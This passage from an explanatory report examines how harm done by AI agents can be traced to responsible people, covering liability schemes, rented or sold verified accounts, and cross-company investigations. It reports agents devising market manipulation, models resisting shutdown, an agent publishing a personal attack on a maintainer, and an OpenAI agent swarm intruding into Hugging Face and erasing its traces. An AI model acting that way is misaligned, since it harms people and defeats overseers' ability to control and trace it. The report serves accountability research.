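The comparison holds for money but is weaker for software. A ship is a single object that eventually has to enter a port, and it is usually worth enough that the owner will pay to get it back. But an agent can run from a copy in another country, and if its account contains 50 euros, no owner will go to court to get it back. Cancelling its registration matters only if the businesses it needs require one. To keep a punished agent from starting again under new credentials, the paper suggests tying a substantial stake to each agent or putting new agents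 from a sanctioned operator on probation.

### Deciding which AI did it

A court that arrests a ship knows which ship hit the pier, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that courts often won't know which AI agent caused a harm. They imagine a man in 2030 who lets his Claude agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and sends out small Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The records show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but no company or user admits to having run it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

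Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human principal, which most of the schemes in the earlier sections try to do. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another, so that the law can punish the right one.

Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because they think punishing humans will often achieve little. The principal may be dead, bankrupt or abroad. Even a careful principal who is easy to find can't watch every decision, since people use agents so that they don't have to. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which trading agents developed schemes to push up a share price and sell, although no human had asked them to. When a shop worker commits a crime for private reasons, the law punishes the worker as well as, or instead of, the employer. Arbel and colleagues want the same option for agents. In their view, agents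 adapt to costs and obstacles whether or not they feel anything.

Punishing the wrong agent would have no effect. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment won't deter her. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and give Betty her savings. A court has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

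With software, it's hard to know which case applies. Seventeen copies may work towards one goal or compete, and models from different companies may act as a team. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. This suggests that a model may resist deletion less if another copy survives, though results from a few models in 2025 may not hold for later ones.

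### A company that agents run

Arbel and colleagues don't try to count agents. They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. A human sets up the A-corp. A public registry records the owner and the company's public keys.
2. The owner gives the master private key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts for it.
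3. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents, as in a delegation chain.
4. A bank or shop checks an agent's token against the registry before dealing with it.
5. The law treats everything that carries a valid token as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp cannot escape by claiming that one of its agents exceeded its job.

If the A-corp causes harm, the victim sues it and a court takes its property. Arbel and colleagues expect this to sort agents into groups without anyone having to inspect their goals. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so it has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals. If it chooses badly, the A-corp's money will be wasted or lost in court. Eventually that A-corp can't pay for the computers it runs on, while better-organised A-corps survive.

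This is a prediction from economic theory. Arbel and colleagues have built a simulation that lets readers watch language models respond to changes in legal penalties, but it cannot show that whole companies of agents would organise themselves as predicted. The argument also assumes that the agents will keep needing the A-corp. An agent whose only task is to publish a stolen file has no use for the A-corp's assets afterwards, much like the person who opens an account for a single theft.

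The A-corp would not clearly solve the router case either. The agent got into the contractor's network with default login details and would never have needed a token. Under the proposal, an act without a token isn't an act of the A-corp, so the FBI would still have only a build number that nobody recognises.

Arbel and colleagues recognize that voluntary registration would leave gaps, because a pedestrian doesn't choose which agent is driving the car that hits her, and a money launderer would rather not check whether an agent is registered. They would eventually require agents to use A-corps for public-facing actions and require businesses to check that they do, possibly making businesses that don't check jointly liable. An unregistered agent would then have trouble buying computing power. This makes the A-corp less of an alternative to tracing than it first appears, because it relies on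 the same gatekeepers as an agent registry and names a human owner.

### The law in Argentina and Delaware

Argentina's bill comes closest to creating such companies. President Javier Milei sent it to the Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). It was still a bill on 2 October, when Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026) included an editor's comment that the bill reflected a fascination with technology more than a real business prospect. Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE feared that Argentina would become a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

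*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter, roughly the person who sets the company up, with unlimited liability. A month later, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall'AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) described the companies as having limited liability and tax breaks. Both may be right if the promoter has unlimited liability and the other investors do not. The difference would matter to a victim, whose compensation could depend on whether the promoter had any money.

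Arbel and colleagues note that in Delaware, where many American companies register, a corporation's directors must be human. A corporation there could let agents do most of the work but couldn't put them on its board. Delaware also lets people form a limited liability company, a simpler kind of business, without disclosing who owns it. An A-corp would instead be run by AIs, with its owners on public record. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that run on voting software. Arbel and colleagues see these as a precedent, although they would drop the usual anonymity.

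### Who keeps the profits

Like the company with 50 euros in the bank, an A-corp with few assets could shield the people who profit from it. Suppose an A-corp earns 10,000 euros a month and pays its owner 9,900. After a year the owner has 118,800 euros and the A-corp has 1,200. If one of its agents then causes 50,000 euros of damage, a victim who wins in court can collect only 1,200. The AI manager may have been as careful as the theory predicts, but it had little to protect because the owner had already taken the money.

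Arbel and colleagues still favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They point out that courts can already hold an owner liable for leaving a company with too little capital, mixing its money with their own or using it to hide a fraud, and that limited liability does not protect an owner who orders a wrongful act. They want courts to apply these rules aggressively to A-corps and would accept unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it. These measures help a victim only when the owner can be identified and is within reach of a court.

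A required deposit or insurance policy would protect the victim without anyone having to trace the owner. If the A-corp had to keep 50,000 euros that its owner could not withdraw, the victim in this example would recover everything, even if the owner had moved abroad under another name. The rule would have to apply before the A-corp started trading, and somebody would have to estimate how much harm its agents could do. A marketplace can work this out from open orders for an agent that sells furniture, but there is no obvious starting figure for an agent that writes code or publishes articles.

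## Does the verified person stay in control after signup?

Schemes that trace an agent to a person work only if whoever passed the signup check still decides what the account does. A deposit doesn't depend on this, because it can be used to pay a victim no matter who was using the account.

The marketplace in the June fraud checked the woman on Monday, and on Tuesday she willingly handed the account to an agent. She stays in charge if she follows what the agent does. But she might sell the account, or rent it out and keep passing checks on the renter's behalf. A thief could take over the account. A partner or employer could force her to verify and then use the account as their own. She could also die or forget about the agent, which would keep listing furniture.

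A service has trouble telling whether a verified person has delegated their access to a program or rented it to someone else. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) proposes that people show a state-issued digital identity to an issuer, which gives them a limited number of anonymous tokens. A person's browser spends one token per session on a participating site, and a program may spend them on the person's behalf. Porcelli counts the "renter", who sells the use of their tokens, among the design's adversaries, but accepts that the design cannot tell a rented token from a delegated one. In both cases, software spends the tokens with the holder's permission, and the site never learns who the software is acting for.

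World's AgentKit lets a verified person hand their proof of being human to an AI agent (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). Someone could presumably register a paying stranger's agent as easily as their own.

### What a verified account costs

Fake accounts are cheap where the only check is a text message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to pass the phone check on more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 sellers and calculate prices from four at a time, drawn from the ten with the most traffic. Over the year to July 2025, passing a check cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to SIM costs and photo ID rules.

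In tests, attempts to verify American Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% with another, largely because many platforms now block virtual numbers. If buyers pay for failures too, a 26-cent check costs about $1.24 per verified account at a 21% success rate and at most 29 cents at a rate over 90%.

Other shops sell ready-made accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found Gmail accounts from about $1.37 and accounts with Amazon's cloud service for $30 to $70. These are asking prices, so they don't show how many accounts were sold or kept working. A cloud account is especially useful for running an agent anonymously, because an investigator who traced the agent to its rented computer would find the name of whoever opened the account instead of the buyer's.

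A document check can add little to the cost of signing up under someone else's identity. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that criminals could buy a scan of someone's ID with a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway meal. They can reuse the pack to open bank accounts and crypto wallets without the victim's knowledge. In that case, the person named in the records did not have control even at signup.

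A money mule lets criminals move money through the mule's own bank account. The name in the bank's records is correct, and the mule can answer when the bank calls. Unlike a victim of identity theft, who may eventually complain, the mule has every reason to keep quiet. In *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*, Schneier (2026) cites an estimate by the tracing firm Elliptic that two markets on Telegram together enable close to $2 billion a month in transactions. That total covers money laundering, stolen data, deepfake tools and much else, so it does not show how many mule accounts there are.

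Hiring checks can fail in the same way. One person shows the documents and does the interview, and somebody else logs in on the first day. DiResta mentions North Korean IT workers who use AI in interviews to get remote jobs at American companies. An employer who repeats the face check will catch a worker who can't get the interviewed person to come back, but if the two are splitting the salary, that person can return for each check.

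People have traded World IDs too, although an iris scan is much harder to fake than a phone check. In 2023, The Block cited a report by the Chinese news site BlockBeats that people in China, where World (then Worldcoin) did not accept signups, were buying iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. Worldcoin acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which somebody had induced people to sign up for an ID that went to a third party's app, so someone other than the person scanned held the ID from the start.

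The evidence for a more recent trade is weaker. Singh (2026), in *Paradigm’s ZachXBT Alleges Sam Altman’s Worldcoin (WLD) of Scam*, describes a screenshot that the investigator ZachXBT posted in April 2026, offering verified accounts for as little as $0.50. The screenshot doesn't prove that anyone bought one. The price is also hard to interpret without knowing which of World's three verification levels the accounts passed, because the lowest needs only a selfie, as Biometric Update notes.

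### Nine million IDs and one million palms

Some IDs have no verified person behind them. DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets* reports that the project's founder, Terrance Kwok, said in a leaked conversation that "quite a lot" of its nine million Human IDs were bots and that the number of verified people was approaching one million. According to the article, anyone could create a Human ID by linking a crypto wallet and social media accounts, and needed a palm scan only to unlock rewards, such as a share of the project's new token. The prospect of free tokens attracted people who ran large numbers of bots.

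Kwok later confirmed to DL News that just under one million IDs were verifiably human. Some of the other eight million may belong to people who never completed the scan, and DL News corrected an early version of its article that had called them all bots. But the project's website advertised more than six million Human IDs at the time, and a service that accepted any of them as proof of a human would, in most cases, have been accepting an ID without that proof. The one million figure also counts only people who passed a scan once.

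### Idena checked its members every few weeks

The best evidence on what happens after a check comes from Idena, a blockchain project that launched in August 2019 and gave each verified human one vote and one share of its rewards. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the accounts up to May 2022. Nikulin co-founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, which makes the paper's unflattering findings more credible.

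Idena re-checked all members every one to three weeks. At a fixed moment, they had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles that bots of the time could not solve. Because everyone was tested at once, hardly anybody could maintain more than one account. Idena also discouraged members from selling their accounts by locking up 20% of what each account earned. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw that money by closing the account, so a buyer had to worry that the seller would do this right after the sale.

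These measures worked against bots and outright sales. Operators instead recruited members, paid them in local currency to solve the puzzles, and kept the keys and the rewards. One Russian operator told Idena's team in December 2020 that he had found more than 500 willing people. The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes of work, including setup, while 15 minutes of labor at Russia's median wage would cost an operator 55 cents.

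Many of the people behind the accounts had never seen their keys, because the operators gave them modified software that hid the keys. Idena added warnings to the puzzle screens, but they had little effect. Some participants may also have been coerced. An Egyptian operator shared footage of children taking part, though Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether the children were paid or thought it was a game.

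Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 groups that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They looked for accounts that acted at the same moment or in sequence, and for earnings that flowed to the operator and did not come back. All 31 groups showed signs that someone other than the members had the keys. Because money also moved between some groups, the researchers counted 23 separate operators. By May 2022, these 23 controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of almost half its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

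Transaction records can show who held the keys, but not what the members had agreed to. Some operators said they provided a service, since members otherwise had to keep a computer running and convert their own rewards. Ohlhaver and colleagues doubt that this explains most cases. Since March 2021, Idena members had been able to delegate the technical work without giving up their keys. The researchers would also have expected a large honest business to advertise and to have some public disputes with its customers, but they found almost no examples of either.

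### A model of accounts changing hands

A simple model shows why frequent checks did not save Idena. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 2% of accounts pass into other hands each month and nobody checks them again. If this happens at a steady rate, the share still with the verified person after *t* months is:

*share = e^(−0.02t)*

That leaves 79% after one year and 49% after three. Now suppose the service re-checks everyone every *T* months, and each re-check returns every lost account to the right person. The share in other hands falls to zero at each check and climbs until the next one. Its average is:

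*average share in other hands = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.02T)) / (0.02T)*

The average is about 11% with yearly checks and 1% with monthly checks. Checks every three weeks, the longest gap Idena allowed, would lower it to 0.7%. At that interval, the average would stay below 7% even if accounts changed hands ten times as fast, well below the 40% that Ohlhaver and colleagues found.

The model's assumption that a re-check returns the account to the verified person fails when that person rents it out willingly, because they can pass the check and hand the account back to the renter. Suppose that half of the 2% of accounts that change hands each month are stolen and half are rented, and that the service checks everyone monthly. Stolen accounts stay at about half a percent of all accounts, while rented ones accumulate and make up about 30% after three years.

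### When renting out an account pays

For someone who cares only about money, renting out an account pays when:

*fee > chance of being caught × loss if caught*

If the renter pays $50 and getting caught would cost the owner $500, the service needs a better than 10% chance of catching the owner for the deal to lose the owner money on average. The chance and the fee must cover the same period. An owner who collects $50 a month for a year and is then certain to lose $500 still comes out $100 ahead.

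Like any suspension, this penalty deters only people who value the account. Renters will look for owners who don't, and even certain detection wouldn't deter those owners. This may be why the reported sellers of World IDs lived in poorer countries than the buyers.

Porcelli's token limit has the same weakness. People cannot use the tokens they rent out, which matters to a regular visitor but not to someone who has no interest in the site. The limit does cap the damage, because anyone who wants more sessions than one person's allowance has to rent from more people. But for now that cap is loose, because the planned European wallets let one person hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and someone renting out tokens could collect a new allowance under each.

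### Which remedy works against which break

The remedies differ most in how well they work when the owner cooperates with the person using the account. This table gives a rough judgement of each.

| | Expiry | Repeated liveness checks | Device-bound keys | Behavioural monitoring | Pseudonym parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off to an agent | Owner has to renew | Show presence, not attention | Little effect | Finds software, which may be allowed | Little effect |
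| Sale | Buyer needs the seller again | Strong | Buyer needs the device | May notice a new user | Buyer needs the seller again |
| Rental | Weak | Weak | Weak | Best when one renter runs many accounts | Some help, from fake tokens |
| Theft | Limits the duration | Strong | Strong unless the thief has the device | May notice a new user | Limits the duration |
| Coercion | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Some help, from a private booth |
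| Death | Strong | Strong | No effect | Weak if the agent carries on as before | Strong |
| Neglect | Some help | Weak | No effect | Weak | Some help |

Expiry is the simplest safeguard. In Porcelli's design, tokens stop working when the issuer changes its key at the end of a set period. Until then, a thief can use stolen tokens, and a person whose state identity has been cancelled can keep using their own. A shorter period reduces the damage but makes honest people return to the issuer more often.

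### Checking the face again

A repeated liveness check helps only if it compares the face with the one from signup, because otherwise any living person would pass. World's Face Auth makes this comparison using a selfie. Haig reports in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* that the company introduced it to curb sales and thefts of World IDs.

Worldcoin's *Operations*, part of the project's white paper, acknowledges that a phone check gives less assurance than returning to the Orb, because phone cameras are less advanced and it is hard to confirm that the phone really ran the check. Criminals already use software that feeds an app a false picture in place of the camera's. Under the white paper's proposal, each service would choose between the convenience of the phone and the security of the Orb.

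World also lets people cancel an ID after selling it. People who return to an Orb can get a new World ID, which cancels the old one. This is meant for those whose ID is lost or stolen, but according to the white paper it also makes buying IDs less profitable, because the seller can take them back. *Further Reading*, Worldcoin's guide for developers, gives a limit of one reset every 14 days. A seller could therefore sell an ID up to 26 times a year, and a sensible buyer would pay very little for one that might stop working within two weeks.

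A reset may not lock the buyer out of accounts opened with the old ID. The new ID looks like a different person to each service, so the guide recommends that services offer a second way to sign in, such as an email address or phone number. If the buyer has added their own email address to the account, they can still sign in.

Services also weaken repeated checks by remembering the result. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) describes sites that store a mark such as "verified for 30 days" in the browser or account. Until the mark expires, the site checks only the device, so a child who borrows a parent's logged-in browser passes as an adult. The freshness rules in some signed chains leave a similar gap between a person's check and an agent's purchase.

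Scanning the owner at every step would defeat the purpose of an agent and reduce privacy, so it makes sense to reserve checks for important actions. Axios reported in April 2026 that DocuSign was testing World ID to confirm that a real human is behind a digital signature. Burt (2026) reported in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* that the company Token had introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. A thief would struggle to pass either check, but someone who rents out an account could pass it for the renter if they were available when it was required.

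### Keys that cannot leave the device

A device-bound key is a private key that a phone or security chip creates and never releases, so malware cannot copy it as it could a password or an ordinary key file. Keys that can be copied to a backup lack this protection. In 2026, attackers stole seven of Humanity Protocol's own keys from backups on a developer's infected computer and used them to create 300 million new tokens, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol key storage error, malware infection lead to massive token breach*. The keys controlled the company's money, not its users' IDs, but a backup of a user's key would be just as easy to steal.

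DiResta suggests that such a device could tie an agent to a person. The agent would show that it acts for whoever controls the device, and the owner could cancel the agent's authority if the device went missing. This would make theft by a stranger in another country much harder. It would protect less against someone who picks up an unlocked phone, or against software that the owner has allowed to operate the phone.

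Thieves can also bypass the key if the service offers an easier way to recover an account. DiResta describes scammers who got Meta's AI chatbot to add their email addresses to other people's accounts, and who then reset the passwords. If a service lets a chatbot or a call centre replace a lost key, its security depends on how well they check who is asking.

A device-bound key makes buying a verified account less convenient, because the buyer has to take delivery of a phone. A renter can leave the phone with its owner and ask for approvals as needed. An operator could also buy 500 cheap phones and enrol a different person on each. The operator would then control all 500 keys, even though each key remained secure on its phone.

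### Watching for a change of hands

Behavioural monitoring looks for signs that someone new is using an account, such as a different location, typing rhythm or spending pattern. It is particularly useful against account rental because an operator needs many accounts to make much money, and accounts under one operator tend to act together. Ohlhaver and colleagues found the 23 operators by looking for this coordinated behaviour. But they warn that Idena's operators had little reason to hide because nobody punished them, and they expect future operators to disguise their transactions.

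Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose 200 of a service's 10,000 accounts change hands in a month, and its software detects 90% of these changes but also flags 5% of the other accounts. It would flag 180 accounts correctly and 490 wrongly. Because nearly three-quarters of the flags would be wrong, the service could not fairly ban all 670 accounts. It could ask for a face check on each one, which would clear the wrongly flagged owners and stop thieves, but owners who rent out their accounts would also pass.

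Agents make monitoring even harder. Once the agent began using the account on Tuesday, the marketplace could no longer learn how the woman typed or when she slept, only how the agent behaved. If she sold the account in March and the buyer kept the same agent running with new instructions, the location and timing of its actions might not change. The marketplace would then have to detect the new owner from a change in what the agent sold.

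### Pseudonym parties

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist, wants people to prove their personhood again and again by turning up. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, calls the events pseudonym parties, and they work as follows:

1. People gather in a closed area before a deadline, after which nobody else may enter. Events in other places close their doors at the same moment, so nobody can attend two.
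2. Attendees leave one at a time, and an organiser scans one code for each. They show no ID and may even wear masks.
3. The organisers publish the list of codes. Anyone who was there can compare its length with the number of people they saw.
4. Each code gives its holder one anonymous token, which works until the next event.

Events might take place weekly, monthly or yearly. A buyer who wants to keep using someone's token must get that person to attend every time. Operators on Idena also had to gather their people for its simultaneous puzzles, but they could do so online. Getting 500 people to a town square every month would be more expensive and easier to notice.

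Ford expects somebody would still hire people to attend, so he adds a defence borrowed from research on electronic voting. Before leaving, each attendee hands in any recording device and enters a curtained booth alone. A machine prints one real token and several fake ones. Only the attendee knows which is real, and they cannot prove it to anyone afterwards. They can sell a fake token, or give one to an abusive partner, and vote secretly with the real one. Someone whose partner watches them too closely for that could use the booth to pass their vote to a person they trust.

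Fake tokens are the only remedy here that gives much protection to a person under coercion. They work only if the buyer can't tell them from real ones, which is easier to arrange for a secret ballot than for a marketplace. A renter who tries to open a seller's account with a fake token will presumably see that it fails. Ford also suggests that social networks could count only likes backed by a real token, but a buyer could test a token by liking an obscure post and watching the count.

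The parties would be hard on people who cannot attend, such as prisoners, those with limited mobility and anyone at work that day. Ford proposes varying the times and letting some people use location tracking to prove where they were, which would reduce their privacy. Anyone who missed an event would have no token until the next one. That might be tolerable for someone who votes online occasionally, but not for someone whose income depends on an agent selling furniture.

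### When the owner dies or stops looking

An agent can keep running after its owner dies, even if no one has done anything wrong. Permissions that expire handle this well, because a dead person cannot renew them. Idena accounts that missed several checks in a row lost their status in stages and eventually closed. If the woman died in April, an agent with a one-month permission would stop by the end of May, while one with a new yearly permission could keep trading until the following spring.

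Her family might want to stop the agent sooner or take over the business. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for shared infrastructure for agents, requires the old controller to authorise a transfer, the new one to confirm it and a central platform or governance process to verify it. The old controller cannot authorise a transfer after death. For lost keys, the design calls for an auditable recovery process and forbids takeovers that bypass the signatures. This protects living owners from thieves who claim to be their heirs. But until the transfer is complete, a statement from the new controller cannot override the old one's authority, so real heirs might have to wait weeks while the agent keeps running. A short expiry date would help them more than the right to apply for control.

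Neglect is harder to detect, because the owner is alive and passes every check. The woman might renew her agent's permission each month with a glance at the camera and never look at what it sells. The marketplace could list the agent's current offers on the renewal screen and ask her to confirm them. She might still tap through without reading, but the list would show the table she never owned to the person most likely to recognise the mistake.

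## Can an action be traced across companies, sub-agents and copies?

Even if the woman who passed the signup check still runs the account and reads everything her agent reports, a stranger cheated by the agent has to trace the harm back to her through the companies and software between them. Two incidents in 2026 show how much success in tracing depends on who is investigating and what records they can access.

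### A volunteer looks for an operator

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in any new contribution. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent published an 1,100-word attack on his character. His first account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), describes the agent as "of unknown ownership".

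Shambaugh asked for forensic tools, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub, where the code request took place. A later post on The Shamblog reports that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that software was acting on its own. He also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone, but the agent was often responding to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly showed when American users were active.

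From the public data, he learned a good deal about the agent and almost nothing about its owner. He asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. Anyone who claimed to be the owner had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing a name.

The operator came forward about a week after the attack but remained anonymous. According to The Shamblog, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own machines to run agents. It had its own accounts and ran inside an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

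Even this confession didn't establish what had happened. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and Shambaugh could check that only against GitHub's logs. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's machine might have held better evidence, but Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator had deleted it.

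Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. Nobody seems to have named the operator publicly since. Several companies probably had information that could help identify the operator, since a server host and a model provider usually keep payment details, and GitHub asks for an email address. Shambaugh could not see those records, and none of the companies had an obvious reason to combine them.

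### Two companies compare evidence

In the second incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was the first to detect the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which helped it reconstruct what the intruder had done. However, its public disclosure on 16 July did not identify whose agents were responsible.

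OpenAI's technical report says the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, its monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in the company's research systems, but nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face.

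The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an account at a third company. When they told Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same third-party account and the hostname (network name) of one of OpenAI's systems. These three matches gave the companies good reason to think they were investigating the same incident.

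The investigators connected the intrusion to OpenAI four days after Hugging Face disclosed it and one day after OpenAI's alert. The agents were still active in Hugging Face's systems a week earlier.

Some details emerged later. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) set out a fuller timeline on 27 July. Three days later the company corrected part of it because an unknown third party had set up one of the outside systems involved, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. In September, researchers outside both companies published *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (Swarm traces), which uses public evidence to reconstruct the behaviour of a swarm of 700 agents. The agents had tried to remove traces of their work, but enough remained for the researchers to study.

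### Why only one trail reached an owner

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated their own end of the trail, and the two investigations connected, so nobody at Hugging Face had to follow the trail from system to system until it reached OpenAI. This method can work even if a record is missing, as long as something on one side of the gap matches something on the other.

Tracing an action across companies requires someone at the company where it started to keep records and be willing to share them. OpenAI had the logs and a security team to read them, and it called Hugging Face because it wanted the stolen credentials cancelled. If OpenAI had noticed nothing or kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname, a strong clue that might eventually have led to OpenAI. But a hostname alone can't rule out that an outsider had broken into OpenAI's system and was using it as cover.

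The only person at the end of the other trail was MJ Rathbun's operator, who could decide whether to be found. A company's agents usually run on systems it owns, while an individual's agent may run on a rented server whose address points to the hosting firm. Shambaugh was also one volunteer working with public data. A company with lawyers might have asked a court to order GitHub or the hosting firm to disclose what it knew.

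The evidence in the two investigations consisted of ordinary logs, leftover files and a confession. Neither relied on a signed delegation chain or an agent registry. Logs can also point to the wrong person. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents edited a wiki under the name of one of its real administrators.

### Four places where a trail breaks

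Signed chains are meant to make tracing less dependent on luck, but they also have weak points. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a customer who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the customer ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To get a refund, the customer needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

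The trail may break inside the agency. Suppose its agent starts a sub-agent to search for fares and gives it the agency's API key, a password for software, instead of a signed grant. The airline would see a valid key but no sign of the sub-agent. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal that this architecture supports, asked for guidance on how a chain should continue when one step relies on cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens. Many existing services work this way, so a long chain is likely to include at least one.

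The agency could also lose the record. If it deletes its logs after 30 days and the customer tries to cancel the flight after three months, the evidence is gone even though no one meant to hide it. Or the agency might refuse to record anything that could make it liable. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture cannot solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened.

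Copying causes a third break. Suppose the agency runs 40 copies of its agent with one key. The airline's log would lead to the agency, which may be all the customer needs, but it wouldn't show which copy bought the ticket. That matters if a malicious web page misled only one of them. Cancelling the key would stop the other 39 as well.

The last kind of trail is incomplete from the start, because an unregistered agent runs on its owner's computer and posts without a credential. Investigators have only the records that the website and its hosting company happen to keep.

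### Copies, edits and mergers

Standards for software identity were not designed for agents that multiply. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two IETF groups discussed this in November 2026 and noted that people working on OAuth had not always distinguished a piece of software from a running instance of it. A shop needs to identify the software to block a faulty product, but an investigator needs to identify the instance to find out what went wrong on a particular day.

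Kühlewind and Birkholz propose giving each running agent a short-lived credential tied to a key that the agent generates and keeps. Someone who copied the agent's files would then have to get a new credential for the copy. But cloning the whole virtual machine while it was running might copy the key too, unless separate hardware held it.

When the same principal starts every copy of an agent, each trail still leads to that person. Copying is a more serious problem when the copies belong to different people. Shambaugh published the full "soul" document describing MJ Rathbun's personality, so anyone can now start an agent with the same character. If another agent appeared with the same opinions and way of swearing, those traits would be very weak evidence of who was running it.

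An agent can also change while its name stays the same. OpenClaw's default instructions let an agent edit its own soul document. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had entered the file, or whether the agent had changed it. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, which could show whether a human had written the combative parts. A delegation chain doesn't normally include that history, so it could prove that the operator had let the agent post on GitHub in January without showing how the agent had changed by February.

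Actions are even harder to trace when agents merge. Suppose Alice and Bob plan a holiday together and combine their agents' memories into one new agent, which books the wrong hotel because of a note that came from Bob's agent. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records, each event refers to one preceding event. That works when an agent starts a sub-agent, but not when two agents merge. A record could list two preceding events, so that the trail led to both Alice and Bob, but somebody would still have to find the note and work out whose agent's memory it came from.

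Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would avoid some of this by making one company responsible for all the agents that carry its tokens. But a company that runs all the agents and keeps good logs may not need to treat them as a single unit. OpenAI's report attributes many steps to individual agents and identifies which of two models they used. Nobody could produce a similar account of MJ Rathbun, because its operator had spread the work over several model providers and then deleted the machine.

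### Why small gaps add up

Even if everyone is honest, a long trail is more fragile than any of its parts. Suppose an action passes through five hops, and each hop keeps its record 95% of the time, independently of the others. The share of trails that survive whole is:

*0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77*

If trails had five hops and the company at each hop kept 95% of its records, almost a quarter of trails would have a gap. With ten hops, only 60% would be complete. To keep 95% of five-hop trails complete, each company would have to keep about 99% of its records.

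If the sender and receiver at each hop both keep a record, and either one is enough, the hop is lost only when both records fail. If each fails 5% of the time, both fail 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), so nearly 99% of five-hop trails would survive. The gain is smaller if both records depend on the same company or computer, because one failure could destroy both.

These figures also assume that people run into gaps at random, but someone who wants to hide will look for them. Suppose 19 of 20 services keep perfect records and the other keeps none. The average is again 95%, but an attacker who knows which service keeps no records will use it every time.

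### How many agents sign their requests

The 2025 AI Agent Index surveyed thirty agent systems and found only one that signed its requests. No newer survey of this kind seems to exist. Visa has nearly 50 AI partners, which suggests that signing has become more common among shopping agents. But those partners joined a payment programme that requires signatures, so they are weak evidence about agents that write code or publish articles.

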